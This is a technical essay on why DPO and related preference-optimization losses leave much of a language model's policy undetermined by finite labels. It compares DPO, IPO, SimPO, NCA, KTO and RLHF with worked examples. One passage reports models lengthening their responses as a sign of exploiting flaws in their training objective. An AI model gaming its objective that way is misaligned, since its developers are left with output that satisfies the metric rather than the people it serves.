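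- If there is no chain in either direction, the fitted probability is arbitrary, and every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

The odds between responses in different components are always arbitrary, but so are the odds between some responses in the same component. Suppose one judge prefers A to C and another prefers B to C. Both labels involve C, so all three responses are in one component, yet no chain of wins links A and B. The loss approaches zero as C's probability vanishes, whatever the odds between A and B. If the judges had disagreed about both A versus C and B versus C, the labels would have determined the odds between A and B.

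The table shows how the number and direction of the labels affect the outcome. All rows use β = 1 and the reference policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and m is any number between 0 and 1.

| Labels | Margins at the lowest loss | Policy (A, B, C) at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B 3 to 1, B over C 3 to 1 | Finite | (0.72, 0.24, 0.04) |
| A over B 3 to 1 | Finite | (0.75m, 0.25m, 1 − m) |
| A over B 3 to 1, B over C 1 to 0 | Finite for A–B, infinite for B–C | Limit (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
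| A over B 1 to 0, B over C 1 to 0 | Infinite | Limit (1, 0, 0) |
| A over B 1 to 0 | Infinite | Limit (m, 0, 1 − m) |
| A over C 1 to 0, B over C 1 to 0 | Infinite | Limit (m, 1 − m, 0) |

Infinite margins and free component masses are therefore separate problems. With the three-to-one labels on A and B alone, every margin is finite but the mass of C is free. With one label for A over B and one for B over C, both margins are infinite, but the only limit is a policy that always answers with A. Adding judges who sometimes disagree makes the infinite margins finite, but the component masses stay free until comparisons link the components.

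### Disjoint pairs

Typical preference data has both problems at once. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses DPO when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Its Proposition 1 states that, for any positive β, the policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the same odds under the reference policy, tend to infinity at every global minimizer of the DPO loss.

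By Corollary 1, a policy is a global minimizer (counting limits as minimizers) if and only if the total probability of all the rejected responses tends to zero and every chosen response keeps some positive probability. The chosen responses don't have to be likely, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

With one label for A over B, for example, the policies (0.9, 0.0003, 0.0997) and (0.03, 0.00001, 0.96999) both make A 3,000 times as likely as B and have a loss of 0.00033. The first raises A's probability from its reference value of 0.4 to 0.9, while the second lowers it to 0.03.

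The chosen response's probability can even tend to zero. If A has probability ε and B has probability ε², the margin is log(1/ε), which grows without bound as ε shrinks. The loss then tends to zero while C's probability tends to one. The corollary's requirement that chosen responses keep a positive probability is therefore stricter than necessary for a policy that only approaches the infimum.

The assumption that pairs are disjoint matters. If judges prefer A to B and B to C, the probabilities of B and C must both go to zero, and C's must fall faster because B is chosen over C. The corollary's description still applies if several pairs share a chosen response, as long as no response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another. Datasets with one accepted response and two or three rejected ones per prompt meet this condition.

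Fisch and colleagues also conclude that β can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but cannot change the limit. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.01, β times the margin must reach 4.6. This means multiplying the odds by about 100 at β = 1 and by about 10^20 at β = 0.1, so the policy at a given loss depends heavily on β.

Developers usually stop training long before the limit. Asadi and colleagues point out that early stopping keeps a model from fitting the hard labels completely but leaves the problem underspecified. At β = 1, a loss of 0.01 requires odds of about 99.5 to 1 between A and B, but those odds allow any division of probability between that pair and C. This division is therefore undetermined at every level of the loss, not only at the minimum.

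### What a different loss can fix

Shifting all the log-ratios in a component by the same amount changes no margin, so a loss that depends only on the margins of labelled pairs cannot determine the component masses. The choice among these losses affects only which margins are optimal. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* gives a version of this argument for models with shared parameters. Pairwise comparisons cannot identify a small parameter change that leaves all the compared differences in log-probability the same.

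Some methods change more than the function applied to the margin. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference policy, while Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) score each response separately. The table compares the results when the data is a single label for A over B, again with β = 1. For methods that do not use pairs, A counts as a good response and B as a bad one.

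| Loss | Condition at the lowest loss | Policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Odds of A over B tend to infinity | Limit (m, 0, 1 − m) |
| DPO with 10% label smoothing | Odds of A over B are 9 | (0.90m, 0.10m, 1 − m) |
| IPO | Odds of A over B are 1.65 | (0.62m, 0.38m, 1 − m) |
| Hinge loss (SLiC) | Odds of A over B are at least 2.72 | (am, (1 − a)m, 1 − m), for any a from 0.73 up to 1 |
| SimPO | Difference in average log-probability per token tends to infinity | Limit (m, 0, 1 − m) |
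| NCA | A doubles and B tends to zero | Limit (0.8, 0, 0.2) |
| KTO with a fixed baseline | A rises and B falls as far as possible | Limit (1, 0, 0) |

**Label smoothing** replaces the hard label with the soft target 1 − ε. Asadi and colleagues call the resulting method Conservative DPO. Its optimum multiplies the reference odds of A over B by [(1 − ε)/ε]^(1/β). With ε = 0.1, this factor is 9 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, so a finite optimum can still be extreme.

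Label smoothing acts like conflicting labels on every compared pair, so the arrows run both ways along each edge and every component has a unique set of finite margins. If judges prefer A to C and B to C, smoothing determines the odds between A and B, which one-sided labels do not. But smoothing adds no links between components, so it doesn't determine how much probability each component gets.

**The hinge loss**, max(0, 1 − β · margin), is zero once the margin reaches 1/β. A minimizer therefore exists even when all the labels favor the same response, but it is not unique. With one label for A and β = 1, every policy that makes A at least 2.72 times as likely as B has zero loss. This loss leaves both the odds between A and B and the mass of C undetermined, whereas DPO with conflicting labels fixes the odds.

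Under the hinge loss, more labels do not always determine a unique optimal margin. If one judge prefers A and another prefers B, the average loss has its minimum value of 1 at every margin from −1 to 1. With three labels for A and one for B, the only optimal margin is 1. The logistic loss has a single optimal margin in both cases.

**SimPO**, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024, divides a response's log-probability by its length in tokens. The loss is −log σ(βd − γ), where d is the preferred response's average minus the rejected response's average, and γ is a constant. With one-sided labels, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so γ does not create a finite target for d.

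Dividing log-probabilities by response length, as SimPO does, changes which policies tie. Suppose the chosen response has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −10, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30. The averages per token are −1 and −1.5. If the log-probabilities fall to −20 and −50, the averages are −2 and −2.5, so the difference is still 0.5 and the loss is the same. But the odds between the two responses have risen from e^20 to e^30. Equal margins imply equal odds within a pair under DPO, but under SimPO they do so only if the responses have the same length. The number of free dimensions for a prompt with K components is still K − 1.

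### IPO's uniqueness theorem

Identity Preference Optimization has a stronger claim to a unique answer, because Azar and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for it. They start from a maximization problem. Let μ be the distribution that generates the responses for comparison, and let p(y ≻ μ) be the probability that a judge prefers y to a response drawn from μ. The policy should maximize the average of p(y ≻ μ) over its own responses, minus β times the reverse KL divergence from the reference. The solution has the same form as in RLHF, with p(y ≻ μ) as the reward:

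π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ μ)/β ) / Z.

This reward is a probability, so it is always finite. Suppose there are only two responses, both μ and the reference give each a probability of one half, and every judge prefers the first. A response ties with itself, which counts as half a win, so the two rewards are ¾ and ¼. The optimal policy gives the first response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO gives it a probability of 1 for every β.

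The maximization problem has exactly one solution for any μ. Even a response that μ never produces has a reward, because it has some probability of beating one that μ does produce. But computing these rewards would require judgments about every response, so Azar and colleagues replace the problem with a regression on pairs. For any two responses y and y′, the optimal margin is [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/β, and the IPO loss is the average squared distance from this margin over pairs drawn from μ.

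This step is where uniqueness can be lost. The theorem assumes that μ gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy, and it considers only policies that do the same. The proof writes each policy as π(y) ∝ exp(s(y)), where s(y) is a score called a logit, and expands the squares. Apart from linear and constant terms, the loss is then

Σ over all pairs y, y′ of μ(y) μ(y′) ( s(y) − s(y′) )².

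A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. If μ(y) is positive for every response, each pair has a positive weight, so the sum is zero only when all the logits are equal. The loss therefore curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same constant to all logits. Adding a constant does not change the policy, so only one policy minimizes the loss.

If μ never produces C, every term that contains s(C) has zero weight, so the logit of C drops out of the loss and can take any value. Azar and colleagues give this case in an appendix, with three responses, a uniform reference policy and a μ that splits its probability equally between the first two. Any policy with the right odds between those two responses is a global minimum, and they explain that the data does not constrain the policy enough to single out π*.

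In a finite dataset, the weight on each pair is not μ(y)μ(y′) but the share of labels that the pair received. The quadratic part of the loss becomes

Σ over labelled pairs of (share of labels) · ( s(y) − s(y′) )²,

and this is zero for any logits that are constant on each component. These are the same directions that leave the DPO loss unchanged. As with DPO, full support of μ does not help, since every unlabelled pair has a weight of zero.

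Redefining μ as the distribution of responses in the dataset does not help either. The theorem would then apply only to policies that give every unseen response a probability of exactly zero, and a language model's output layer cannot produce a probability of exactly zero. Even among those policies, uniqueness would require labelled pairs that link all the seen responses.

In the A–B–C example with three labels for A and one for B, the optimal IPO margin at β = 1 is 0.25, compared with 1.10 for DPO. Under IPO, the odds of A over B are therefore 1.28, and every policy (0.56m, 0.44m, 1 − m) reaches the lowest loss.

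Azar and colleagues write that IPO, unlike DPO, always regularizes its solution towards the reference policy. On a finite dataset, this is true only of the odds between responses in the same component. As β grows, the target margin shrinks to zero and A and B return to their reference odds of one to one. But the policy (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) also has those odds, and its reverse KL divergence from the reference is 1.39. In the original maximization problem, a large enough β would bring the policy arbitrarily close to the reference. *The Importance of Online Data* also gives a counterexample for IPO.

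### Why a unique optimum can still depend on the sampling

Even when the labels link all the responses, the IPO optimum depends on which pairs the judges compared. Fisch and colleagues show this with responses in a known order. Suppose judges prefer A to B and B to C, with one label each, and let t be the target margin. IPO gives both pairs a margin of t, so A leads C by 2t. If a judge then compares A with C directly and prefers A, that pair also has a target margin of t. The optimum then gives A–B and B–C margins of 2t/3 each, so A's lead over C shrinks to 4t/3 even though A won the new comparison. The optimum is unique both before and after the extra label.

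*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies this dependence in the population form of IPO. It derives the closed form π* given above and proves that π* is the only solution if μ has full support and the comparison graph is connected. Connectivity is redundant here because full support already links every pair, but on a finite dataset connectivity is the condition that fails.

Full support is necessary because the proof ends by dividing by μ(y), which is a factor on both sides of the equation for each response. If μ never produces a response, the equation for that response is 0 = 0 and doesn't constrain the policy.

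Even when IPO has a unique solution for each μ, that solution can depend on μ. Suppose response 1 beats each of responses 2 and 3 with probability 0.55, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.95. If μ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the average win rates of responses 1 and 2 are 0.510 and 0.505, so with a uniform reference IPO gives response 1 the highest probability. If μ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the win rates are 0.545 and 0.855, so IPO gives response 2 the highest probability, even though response 1 beats it in direct comparison. Both choices of μ have full support.

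*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed sampling distribution avoids such reversals for all possible preferences. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, IPO puts the responses in the same order (relative to the reference) for every μ, though the gaps between them still vary. In that case, DPO's population optimum does not depend on μ at all, as long as μ has full support. IPO therefore gives finite margins, but its solution partly depends on how the developers chose the comparisons.

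### Losses that score single responses

NCA and KTO do not work with margins, so a shift in both log-ratios can change their loss. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) introduces NCA for prompts with several rated responses. Each response has a weight w, computed from its rating, and the weights for a prompt sum to one. If there are n rated responses and r is a response's implicit reward, its contribution to the loss is

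−w log σ(r) − (1/n) log σ(−r).

As the response becomes more probable, the first term falls and the second rises. They balance where e^r = n · w. If A and B have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and β = 1, A's probability is multiplied by 1.5 and B's by 0.5. If the reference probability of each is 0.4, A ends up at 0.6 and B at 0.2, which leaves 0.2 for C. This is the policy with m = 0.8, and it has the same DPO loss as one that answers with C 96% of the time.

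For a simple pair, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the loss as

−log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l),

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response's terms are lowest at r_w = log 2, so at β = 1 its probability doubles. The rejected response's term has no finite minimum, and its probability tends to zero. NCA thus still has an infinite margin on hard labels, but it no longer leaves the chosen response's probability free.

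For a prompt with N possible responses and one labelled pair, DPO with conflicting labels leaves N − 2 free dimensions. NCA with soft weights leaves N − 3, because it fixes both labelled probabilities. This also fixes the total probability of the unseen responses, but not how it is divided among them. With three responses, the policy is fully determined, because C is the only unseen one. With long answers, the extra constraint hardly matters. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses β = 0.01 in its example code, and at that value the optimal r_w multiplies the chosen response's probability by 2^100, or about 10^30. If the reference gave that response a probability of 10^(−40), the new value is about 10^(−10), and almost all the probability still belongs to unseen responses.

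KTO trains on responses labeled individually as good or bad. *KTO* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that it matched or outperformed methods that use preference pairs. *MR-Align* (2025) writes the loss as the average of λ − v, where λ is a constant for each type of label and v is the value of a response relative to a baseline. As the log-ratio increases, v rises along a sigmoid curve for a good response and falls for a bad one. If the baseline stays fixed, lowering the log-ratios of the good response A and the bad response B together raises the loss on A and lowers the loss on B, and these changes cancel only by coincidence.

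However, the sigmoid's slope is close to zero at both ends, so KTO's loss does little to restore a good response's probability once it has fallen far below the baseline. DPO's loss on a single pair has a steep slope whenever the margin is strongly negative.

Guo and colleagues expected KTO and NCA to avoid the problem of undetermined probabilities and tested both on Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model. They treated growth in response length during training as a sign that a model was exploiting flaws in its objective. With β = 0.1, KTO raised the average response length from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell by 6.64%. After they tried several values of β for each method, both KTO and NCA had higher win rates than DPO on this dataset. On another model, Mistral-7B, DPO won 19.8% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 14.6% for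 KTO and 13.4% for NCA, but it scored lower than either on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

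## Does training a separate reward model remove the freedom?

RLHF fixes a reward before it optimizes the policy, and a finite reward for every response determines a unique policy. RLHF therefore avoids DPO's problem only if the labels determine the reward.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that the two-stage route, which in their version of RLHF uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is more restrictive than DPO. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for the same dataset, every policy RLHF can produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot be produced by RLHF.

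Any policy that RLHF derives from a best-fitting reward also minimizes the DPO loss. A policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so no policy can have a lower DPO loss than a best-fitting reward's loss. The optimal policy for a best-fitting reward reaches this minimum, because its implicit reward differs from the original reward only by a constant for each prompt, which leaves the loss unchanged.

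### A counterexample that needs a zero probability

Xu and colleagues show that the RLHF set is strictly smaller, using an example with three responses and a single label, which favours y₁ over y₂.

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As with other one-sided labels, minimizing the DPO loss only requires y₂'s probability to vanish relative to y₁'s, so the policy can assign 90% of the probability to y₃. RLHF cannot produce that policy because its closed-form solution multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of a finite reward, and y₃'s reference probability is zero.

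The argument therefore depends on the zero in the reference policy. Suppose instead that the reference gives y₃ a probability of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each, and that β = 1. If the reward model scores y₃ about 6.1 points above y₁, and y₂ far below both, RLHF produces almost exactly the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9). The label doesn't involve y₃, so this reward model fits the label as well as one that scores y₃ low.

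More generally, DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model have the same set of optimal policies if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, as language models normally do. Let π be any DPO minimizer with positive probabilities. Its implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) is finite and fits the labels as well as any reward can. Multiplying π_ref by the exponential of that reward over β gives back π, whose probabilities already sum to one, so π is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. This assumes that the reward model can represent any list of rewards and that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum.

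### The freedom moves into the reward of C

This central part of the view that DPO and RLHF are equivalent is correct. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe a one-to-one correspondence between the maximum-likelihood reward and the DPO policy. They conclude that DPO and RLHF give the same policy when β in the DPO loss equals the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF. The result holds even when judges have different reward functions.

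However, when several rewards fit the labels equally well, the correspondence pairs a set of rewards with a set of policies, so RLHF has the same freedom as DPO.

In the A–B–C example, the reference policy is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and judges prefer A to B three times in four. The best-fitting rewards are (ln 3, 0, c), where c can be any number because no label involves C. Each value of c gives one optimal policy, shown here for β = 1.

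| Reward of C | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Reward-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.562 |
| 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.562 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.562 |
| 5.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.562 |

The combined probability of A and B is m = 1.6/(1.6 + 0.2e^c). It approaches one as c falls and zero as c rises, so varying c produces every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. C keeps its reference probability only if the reward model happens to give it a score of c = ln 2, or about 0.69. An error that raises c by 1 multiplies the odds of C over A by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

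### What the second stage adds

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may overrate unseen responses, and attribute both methods' weakness to the narrow coverage of preference data. They think PPO has an advantage because it uses the policy's own samples, which include responses outside the dataset. The KL penalty applies to those samples too. In a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO and the reward model both overrated some unseen responses, but PPO with the penalty kept the probabilities of those responses low.

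At the exact optimum, however, the penalty cannot correct the reward of C. It determines how far the policy should move for a given reward, and the table already includes its full effect. With c = 5.26, the best trade-off between reward and divergence is to answer with C 96% of the time. DPO reaches the same policy without evaluating the penalty on samples, because every DPO minimizer is optimal for its own implicit reward.

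The reward determines the policy, so all the freedom the labels leave is in the reward model. Developers can limit that freedom there, for example by clipping scores to a fixed range or rescaling them.

Suppose all rewards must lie between −ln 3 and ln 3, and the reward model still fits the labels exactly. A's reward must then exceed B's by ln 3, so B's reward can be at most 0. C's reward minus B's ranges from −ln 3, when B has 0 and C has −ln 3, to 2 ln 3, when B has −ln 3 and C has ln 3, so m must lie between 0.47 and 0.96. This excludes the policy with m = 0.04, but C can still have any probability from 0.04 to 0.53.

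| Largest allowed reward, in absolute value | Range of m at β = 1 | Range of m at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.47 to 0.96 | 0.00003 to almost 1 |
| ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55 | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.67 to almost 1 |

The last row has the tightest limit that still allows a reward difference of ln 3 between A and B, and even that limit leaves a range of policies. With a looser limit and a small β, almost any policy remains possible.

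Limits on rewards are more effective against very improbable responses. If every reward lies between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most exp(2R′/β). For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million. A response with a reference probability of 10^(−30) stays below 10^(−21), whereas the DPO loss would let it take nearly all the probability. But the limit applies to each response separately, so many unseen responses can gain probability together. If their combined reference probability is one in a million, a factor of 485 million is enough for them to take most of the probability.

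### Coverage and the case for online sampling

*The Importance of Online Data* makes the theoretical case for RLHF in terms of coverage. Its strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant C_glo such that

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y.

C_glo must be at least the reciprocal of the smallest reference probability, because one possible policy always gives the response that is least likely under the reference. It is 5 in the A–B–C example and at least 10^94 when there are 10^94 possible twenty-token responses. A weaker condition, local KL-ball coverage, requires a bound on the same ratio only for policies whose average reverse KL divergence from the reference is below a chosen limit.

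Under global coverage, DPO falls short of the optimal value of the RLHF objective by at most order C_glo · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on samples from the reference policy. For RLHF, local coverage is enough if rewards are bounded. Its shortfall is then at most of order C_loc · √ε, where ε is now the reward model's mean squared error and C_loc is the coverage constant for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β.

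That limit on the divergence follows from the closed-form solution. The reverse KL of an RLHF policy from the reference policy equals the RLHF policy's average of r/β minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference policy's average of r/β, so the divergence is at most the difference between the two averages. Both averages lie between −R′/β and R′/β, so the divergence is at most 2R′/β.

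DPO has no such guarantee when global coverage fails. In the three-response counterexample described earlier, which proves Proposition 4.1, the DPO policy has infinite reverse KL. Proposition 4.2 extends this result to IPO, where it holds even if the policy exactly minimizes the population loss.

Both propositions rely on a reference probability of zero, as does the example by Xu and colleagues. The propositions establish that DPO can give positive probability to responses that have zero probability under the reference policy, while RLHF with finite rewards cannot. A language model used as the reference gives every response positive probability, so the advantage of RLHF then depends on the size of the rewards.

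The paper concedes that if the learned reward of the third response tends to infinity, RLHF also puts all its probability there, so the same counterexample applies to RLHF. It considers this unrealistic because a neural network would have to output an unbounded number, and because RLHF developers usually clip or normalize rewards. It finds no equally natural limit on DPO's implicit reward, partly because a response's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so modest changes at each token can add up to a large number in a long answer.

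An appendix gives a construction that also works when every reference probability is positive. Suppose all true rewards are zero and β = 1. One response has a reference probability of 1/160,000, and its implicit reward is too high by 20. All other implicit rewards are correct. The mean squared error under the reference policy is only 400/160,000 = 0.0025, but the policy gives that response a probability of 99.97%. The forward KL divergence is about 8, and a rarer response with a larger error can make it arbitrarily large.

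A reward model that made the same error would lead RLHF to the same policy. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 prevents this at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1. If every true reward is −1 and the reward model gives the rare response a reward of 1, that response's weight relative to the others again rises by a factor of e^20, and its probability is again 99.97%.

The guarantee for RLHF can also be very weak. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, it must cover all policies with a reverse KL of up to 20. One such policy gives a probability of 29% to a response that the reference produces with probability 10^(−30), which makes C_loc greater than 10^29. The proof needs the ratio only for the true optimum and the RLHF policy, so e^20 could replace C_loc if the true rewards are also between −1 and 1. Even then, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls below 1 only if the mean squared error is below about 4 × 10^(−18).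 At β = 1, the factor is e², or about 7.4, and the theorem is much more informative.

*The Importance of Online Data* calls the equivalence of DPO and RLHF "folklore" that often relies on assuming the implicit reward is accurate for every response. Under that assumption, both methods would reach the true optimum. However, the two methods have the same set of solutions whether or not the rewards are accurate.

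### Fewer parameters and faster learning

A reward model might still have an advantage if it can describe preferences with fewer parameters than a policy needs. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares how quickly the two methods improve with more data. It assumes that rewards are linear functions of d_R features and that policies are log-linear, meaning that log-probabilities are linear in d_P features up to a constant for each prompt. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that both methods solve their optimization problems exactly.

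With n labelled pairs, and leaving out coverage factors and the cost of regularization, the shortfall in true reward is of order

√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Suppose both dimensions are 1,000 and β = 0.1. With 10,000 pairs, these expressions are 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. They are equal at 100,000 pairs, and at a million DPO's is lower, 0.01 against 0.03. Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have more parameters than labelled pairs, which favours RLHF. A reward dimension much smaller than the policy dimension favours RLHF further. If developers tune β to the amount of data, DPO's rate becomes √(d_P/n), and the two rates then differ mainly in their dimensions.

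DPO can do better than RLHF when no linear function represents the true reward. RLHF then has an additional error that more data cannot remove. In DPO, lowering β as n grows can shrink the corresponding error if the policy class contains the optimal policy.

The factors omitted from these rates measure coverage. For RLHF, the factor is computed from the differences in reward features between the two responses in each pair. If no compared pair differs along some direction in feature space, the full bound never falls below F, the maximum allowed size of the reward parameters, no matter how many labels there are. Nika and colleagues say that poor coverage remains a problem for both methods.

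Shared features can nevertheless determine the reward of an unseen response. Suppose the reward in the A–B–C example is w times a single feature, which equals 1 for A, 0 for B and ½ for C. The labels then fix w at ln 3, so C's reward is ½ ln 3. With β = 1, the only solution is m = 0.82. A DPO policy whose log-ratios depend on the same feature would have the same solution. A separate reward model therefore removes the freedom only if its structure connects unseen responses to labelled ones more tightly than the policy's structure does, and the accuracy of the resulting answer depends on how accurate that connection is.

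### What a low loss guarantees

Even if the loss does not determine the policy, it may still guarantee something useful about it. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as the problem of predicting which of two responses to a prompt a judge will choose. It measures success by contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the probability of the preferred response relative to the other is higher under the policy than under the reference, with half credit for ties.

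Their Theorem 4 relates this accuracy to the population loss:

best possible accuracy − policy's accuracy ≤ √( 2 × excess loss ),

where the excess loss is the amount by which the policy's loss exceeds the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. An excess loss of 0.005 means that the accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below the best possible value.

In the A–B–C example, the policies with m = 0.8 and m = 0.04 both have an excess loss of zero on comparisons of A and B, so both have the best possible accuracy, 75%, although one usually answers with A and the other with C. Wills and colleagues say explicitly that the measure doesn't establish that generated responses are better, because both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio improves, and the preferred response can remain less probable than the other.

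The inequality holds for any function that predicts choices between pairs, including a reward model. High accuracy on new comparisons of A and B would therefore not be evidence about the reward of C. Testing the reward model on pairs that include C would provide that evidence, but requires new labels.

Wills and colleagues also analyse an error that RLHF and DPO share because both predict preferences from differences between scores. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each three times in four. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 3 ln 3, or 3.3, but differences between scores always add up to zero. Scoring all three equally gives the lowest possible loss, 0.693, whereas predicting the actual frequencies would give 0.562. A larger network cannot reduce this gap. The best policy is still unique when all three pairs are labelled, even though it describes the preferences poorly. Conversely,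 a dataset that Bradley–Terry describes perfectly can have many policies that minimize the loss.

### Does equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different limit on the equivalence. According to their Theorem 3.5, the two methods optimize the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in every labelled pair. This condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward difference to overcome. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset violated the condition.

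DPO and RLHF can be equivalent without this condition, although it matters for what the trained model writes. Suppose the reference policy in the A–B–C example is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and judges still prefer A to B three times in four. With β = 1, both methods triple the reference odds of A over B, from 1/8 to 3/8. They agree even though B remains more probable than A, which violates the condition.

The theorem's proof reaches a different conclusion because it treats labels in two ways. It assumes that labels occur with their Bradley–Terry probabilities when showing that the methods agree if the condition holds, so the optimal margins are finite. To show that they disagree if the condition fails, it uses a pair whose labels all favour the same response, for which a larger margin lowers the DPO loss. One-sided labels have this effect whether or not the condition holds. A reward model trained on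 those labels would also have an infinite reward difference, so the disagreement comes from comparing DPO on one-sided labels with RLHF on the true reward.

Even when the condition holds, the proof uses strict convexity to show only that every DPO minimizer has the same odds as the RLHF optimum on labelled pairs. This leaves the component masses free, so the policies can still differ. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues also require the labelled pairs for each prompt to form a connected comparison graph before they conclude that whole policies are equal. They expect datasets with reasonable coverage to meet this requirement. If the graph includes only labelled responses, a single pair is enough to meet it, but the unseen responses still have free masses. No language dataset comes close to meeting the requirement if the graph includes every possible response.

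Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), a proposed remedy, subtracts a number computed from the reference policy from β times each margin. This requires a larger margin on labelled pairs, but the loss still depends on the policy only through those margins, so CPO leaves the same component masses free as DPO. CPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO.

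## Which of the equal-loss policies does training reach?

Many policies have the same loss, but a training run ends at one of them. The run starts at the reference policy and changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The final policy depends on the starting point, the optimizer, and how parameter changes that affect one response's probability also affect the probabilities of others.

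### One free logit per response

Suppose every response has its own trainable logit z_y, with π(y) proportional to exp(z_y). The loss on A–B labels then depends only on z_A − z_B. Gradient descent therefore raises z_A and lowers z_B by the same amount, and leaves z_C unchanged.

In the A–B–C example, the reference policy is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), β = 1, and the labels prefer A to B three to one. The difference z_A − z_B must therefore grow by ln 3, so z_A rises by half of that and z_B falls by the same amount. This multiplies A's weight by √3 and divides B's by √3, giving weights of 0.69, 0.23 and 0.20 for A, B and C. Dividing by their sum, 1.12, gives the policy (0.62, 0.21, 0.18). The policy that answers with C 96% of the time has the same loss, but gradient descent from this reference never gets close to it.

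C's probability fell from 0.20 to 0.18 because the combined weight of A and B grew. With the reference policy (0.01, 0.79, 0.20) and the same labels, that combined weight shrinks, because multiplying 0.01 by √3 adds only 0.007 while dividing 0.79 by √3 removes 0.33. Training ends near (0.03, 0.68, 0.30), so C gains probability even though the gradient on its logit is always zero. At any moment in training, C's probability rises if the rejected response is more probable than the chosen one, and falls if the rejected response is less probable.

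When labels are one-sided, the policy also depends on when training stops. If the only label is for A over B and training starts from (0.01, 0.79, 0.20), C's probability rises to 0.53, at the point where A and B are equally likely, then falls toward zero as A's probability approaches 1. The loss is already down to 0.013 at C's peak, and a developer who stops there has a model that answers with C more than half the time. The limit is (1, 0, 0), one end of the range of equal-loss policies (m, 0, 1 − m).

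The same reasoning covers any comparison graph. Each label raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount, so the sum of the logits in a component never changes. If a finite minimum exists, gradient descent with small steps ends at the minimizer whose logits are closest to the reference policy's in Euclidean distance. RLHF would produce the same policy from rewards that average zero within every component, which gives each unseen response a reward of zero. For example, if the reference probabilities are equal and the labels favor A over B and C over D by three to one, with no other comparisons, gradient descent gives A, B, C and D probabilities of (0.375, 0.125, 0.375, 0.125). No label compares A with C, so their equal probabilities come entirely from the implicit convention that rewards average zero within each component.

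Natural gradient descent uses a different convention, measuring the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the parameters change. For a single A–B pair, it moves probability directly from B to A and leaves C's probability unchanged.

| Reference policy (A, B, C) | Gradient descent on logits | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | (0.62, 0.21, 0.18) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
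| (0.01, 0.79, 0.20) | (0.03, 0.68, 0.30) | (0.03, 0.77, 0.20) |

Adam, a common optimizer for language models, rescales each parameter's step separately. With a single pair, the two logits still move by equal and opposite amounts, but in a larger component the sum of the logits can change.

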